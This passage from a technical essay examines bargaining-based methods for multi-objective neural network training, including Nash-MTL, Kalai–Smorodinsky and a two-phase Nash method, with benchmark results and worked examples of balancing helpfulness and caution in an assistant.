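The feasible set in step 2 is convex because the gains are linear in Δ. The equation in step 3 comes from maximising the sum of the logarithms of the gains. Lengthening an update that helps every objective increases every gain, so the best update has the full permitted length. The sum of logarithms rises fastest in the direction of the sum of the objectives' gradients, each divided by that objective's gain. The best Δ must point in this direction, because otherwise turning it slightly would raise the sum of logarithms.

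With two objectives, the method amounts to scaling both gradients to the same length and adding them. Suppose a network has two parameters, the helpfulness gradient is (4, 0) and the caution gradient is (−0.6, 0.8). A step of length 1 along the sum of the unscaled gradients would raise helpfulness by 3.9 and lower caution by 0.4. A Nash step of the same length would raise helpfulness by 1.8 and caution by 0.45, which is 45 per cent of the largest increase possible for each objective with a step of that length.

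With two objectives the fractions are always equal, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same update as Nash's. A good result for Nash-MTL on two objectives therefore isn't evidence for Nash's rule over Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

The rules can differ with three or more objectives. An earlier method, IMTL-G, uses an update at the same angle to every gradient, which gives every objective the same fraction of its fastest possible improvement. Navon and colleagues point out that IMTL-G's updates may not be Pareto-optimal. Roth found the same weakness in the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for more than two bargainers.

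### Where many small bargains lead

Navon and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, Nash-MTL approaches a point from which no small step improves every objective. If the losses are convex, that point is on the Pareto frontier. But the finished network may not be the Nash solution to the whole training problem, because each update is a separate bargain with the current network as the disagreement point d.

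Suppose a network has two parameters, and its two losses are the squared distances from the points (0, 0) and (6, 0). Training starts at (0, 8), which is 8 away from the first point and 10 from the second. Scaling the two gradients to equal length before adding them reduces both distances at the same rate. Both fall by 6, to 2 and 4, when the network reaches the line between the two points, where no further step can reduce both losses. A single Nash bargain with the starting network as the disagreement point d would end at distances of about 2.4 and 3.6.

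Replacing the caution score with its square root changed the one-off Nash solution, but bargaining in small steps avoids this problem. The replacement would change the length of the caution gradient but not its direction, so Nash-MTL would follow the same path as before.

The method depends instead on how the network's designers measure distances between parameter settings. If they rescale one parameter, the angle between the gradients changes, and the finished network may balance the two objectives differently even though neither has changed. A compromise between helpfulness and caution would be hard to defend if it depended on that choice of scale.

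### What the Nash-MTL benchmarks measured

Navon and colleagues tested the method on predicting 11 properties of molecules (QM9), three tasks for indoor scenes (NYUv2) and two tasks for street scenes (Cityscapes). The table shows the percentage by which a shared network did worse than separate networks, on average across the tasks. A negative number means the shared network did better.

| Method | QM9 | NYUv2 | Cityscapes |
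|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of losses | 177.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 |
| Sum of logarithms of losses | 77.8 | 4.4 | 14.1 |
| Uncertainty weighting | 108.0 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| Nash-MTL | 62.0 | −4.0 | 6.8 |

The plain sum gives every loss a weight of 1, so beating it doesn't show that Nash-MTL would beat a well-tuned weighted sum. On QM9, minimizing the sum of the logarithms of the losses achieved most of Nash-MTL's improvement over the plain sum. This method is unaffected by the units of the losses, but it doesn't account for conflicts between gradients. Uncertainty weighting, a weighted sum whose weights come from estimates of each task's uncertainty, had a better average than Nash-MTL on Cityscapes.

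The NYUv2 result is the strongest of the three. Nash-MTL did better than the plain sum on all nine measures, so anyone who cared about those measures would prefer it. This is good evidence for Nash-MTL as a training method, but it doesn't help us choose between points on the Pareto frontier, where improving one objective worsens the other.

On Cityscapes, Nash-MTL did better than uncertainty weighting on three of the four measures and worse on the other. Nash-MTL had the better average rank, but uncertainty weighting had the better average percentage. Picking a winner requires deciding how much a percentage point on one task is worth on another, which a bargaining rule was supposed to settle.

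In a further test with ten robot tasks, Nash-MTL succeeded 91 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a basic shared network and 90 per cent for a separate network for each task. It took 40.7 seconds per training episode, against 7.3 for the basic network. Recomputing the weights only once every 100 steps cut this to 7.9 seconds but lowered the success rate to 87 per cent.

Others have since adapted the method. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) uses the asymmetric Nash solution, which can weight a main task differently from the auxiliary tasks that support it. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) treats the specialised parts of a single network, called experts, as the bargainers and combines them using the same equation.

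### Equal fractions for two groups

Han and colleagues use the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution when two groups of people have to share one predictive model. The disagreement point is the error of a baseline that makes the same prediction for everyone. Each group's best case is the error of a model fitted to that group alone.

The experiments used linear models with one feature at a time to predict the incomes of full-time workers in the 2018 American Community Survey. There were 400 cases, one for each combination of 50 states, four features and two ways of dividing workers (by sex or by race). In 26 per cent of cases, one group could gain more than twice as much accuracy as the other.

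The most striking case was predicting income from age in North Dakota, where non-white workers had about ten times as much to gain as white workers. Han and colleagues compared the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution with minimax regret, which minimises the larger of the two groups' shortfalls from their best cases. Minimax regret gave non-white workers 82 per cent of their possible improvement and white workers −74 per cent, making predictions for white workers worse than the baseline. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gave both groups 57 per cent.

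This is a good reason to avoid minimax regret if nobody should end up below the baseline. The Nash and egalitarian solutions also leave nobody below d, so it isn't a reason to prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to them. The equal percentages aren't a reason either, because the rule equalises them by definition. Measured in units of error, non-white workers still gained about ten times as much, which an egalitarian would object to.

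The baseline predicts the average for the whole sample, which in a mostly white state will usually be close to the average for white workers. Some of the possible improvement for non-white workers may therefore come from correcting the average rather than from using age as a predictor. If Han and colleagues had measured each group's improvement from its own average, the gap between the groups might have been smaller and the chosen model different.

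To find the frontier in each case, they trained models with 10,001 weightings of the two groups' errors, then picked each rule's solution from the results. So even the Kalai–Smorodinsky model came from minimising a weighted sum, and the rule only selected the weight. When losses are convex, a company that searched over enough weights could reach any of the three solutions, but it would still need a reason to choose one.

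### Letting the objectives compete first

*Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (Foglia, Pisani and Colao, 2026) gets the disagreement point from a contest between parts of the network being trained. Its main test trains a network to approximate the solution to Burgers' equation, a standard equation for fluid flow. The three objectives are to reduce the error in the left, middle and right thirds of the space, and each has its own subnetwork.

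In the first phase, each subnetwork reduces only the error in its own third until the network is close to a Nash equilibrium, where no subnetwork can reduce its own error by changing alone. The errors at that point become d. In the second phase, the whole network trains on a version of the Nash target, while the method pulls the network's parameters back towards the equilibrium, less strongly over time.

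The target only approximates Nash's. The method first passes each gain through a smoothing function to avoid taking the logarithm of a negative gain. With the settings in the experiment, this function turns a gain of 0 into 0.14 and a gain of 0.1 into 0.19. An objective can therefore end up below d without making the target undefined, and changing the units of one error can change the answer. The distortion is probably not negligible, since many of the final errors were only about 0.2.

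Foglia and colleagues compared the method with five others over ten random starts. At the highest learning rate (the size of the training steps), its total error was 1.15, against 1.22 for the best rival, PCGrad. The difference was smaller than the typical variation between runs, and PCGrad did better in the right third. At the lowest learning rate, the new method's total error was 1.33, against 2.09 for the best rival. But its first phase always used a learning rate of 0.1, while the rivals took much smaller steps from the start, which could explain much of the gap.

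Foglia and colleagues did not compare the method with Nash-MTL or a tuned weighted sum. Omitting the weighted sum matters more because they ranked the methods by total error, which a network can be trained to minimise directly. They also tested the method on an image generator, where adding the bargaining phase produced better images than the first phase alone, but they made no other comparison.

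A competitive equilibrium is an attractive disagreement point, d, because it describes what happens when the bargainers don't cooperate. It makes sense here because each subnetwork handles a third of the space. In a language model, the same parameters affect both helpfulness and caution. Someone would first have to assign some of them to each objective, and that assignment would affect d.

### Choosing a baseline for a language model

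Researchers who train language models to be both helpful and harmless often ask the developer for weights, as in the two methods described at the beginning, *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* and *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*. Han and colleagues suggest that their approach might help evaluate language models on different benchmarks, but they didn't test this.

Nash learning from human feedback is a method based on Nash equilibrium, not the Nash bargaining solution. It searches for a model whose replies people would prefer to those of any competing model at least half the time. It has no disagreement point and doesn't maximise a product of gains.

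If the company trained its assistant with one of the three bargaining rules, the most convenient choice of d would be the network it has when the bargaining stage begins. Like last year's assistant, this baseline favours whichever objective the developers favoured earlier. If they trained first for helpfulness and reached (8, 0), the Nash solution would be (9, 0.5), but if they trained first for caution and reached (0, 4), it would be (1, 4.5). Both scores improve in either case, so a chart of the results would look like a success.

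Han and colleagues argue against baselines of this kind. They say the baseline should be fixed before the bargaining and have a clear meaning, and that a model which already embodies a compromise is generally unsuitable. An existing system can serve as the baseline if it clearly represents the state of affairs before the new model. They also say that changing the baseline creates a different bargaining problem, so it does more than test the robustness of the first answer.

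Their usual baseline, the same prediction for everyone, doesn't carry over well to an assistant. The closest equivalent is to give every request the same stock reply, such as a polite refusal, but that would score (0, 5), the same as not releasing the assistant, and leave nothing to bargain over. The company could instead use a simple assistant that refuses any request containing a word from a fixed list and answers the rest. If that scored (4, 1), the Nash solution would be (6, 2). But the baseline's scores would depend on the list, so the company would have to justify the listed words before it could justify the compromise.
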